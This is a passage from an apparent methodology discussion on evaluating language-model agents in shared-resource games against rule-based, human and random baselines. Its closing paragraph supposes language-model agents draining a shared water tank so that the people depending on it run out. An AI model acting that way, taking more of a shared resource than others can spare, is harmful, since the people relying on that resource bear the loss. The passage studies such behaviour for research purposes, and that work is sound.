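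Rule-based agents can send fixed sentences, such as a request to take no more than 5 liters, but they can't compose their own, which may make them a poor comparison for agents that argue and persuade. To test whether the content of messages matters, a researcher could give language-model agents messages recorded in a different society. The agents would read just as much text, but none of it would be a reply to anything in their own group.

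Groups of people may be a better baseline for claims about conversation. *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* compared seven simulated games of Dungeons & Dragons with 985 games played by people, and found that language models were less creative and more cohesive than people. This comparison can show that the models differ from people, but not whether the models' behavior requires reasoning.

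The third objection is that harm matters whatever causes it. Suppose only 40 liters flow into the tank each round. Random agents would empty it after about 23 rounds. If language-model agents do the same, the comparison gives no reason to call them greedy, but the people who depend on the tank still run out of water. The researcher should therefore report both how often the tank ran dry and how the agents compared with the baselines. A limit of 3 liters per agent would prevent the shortage with either kind of agent.
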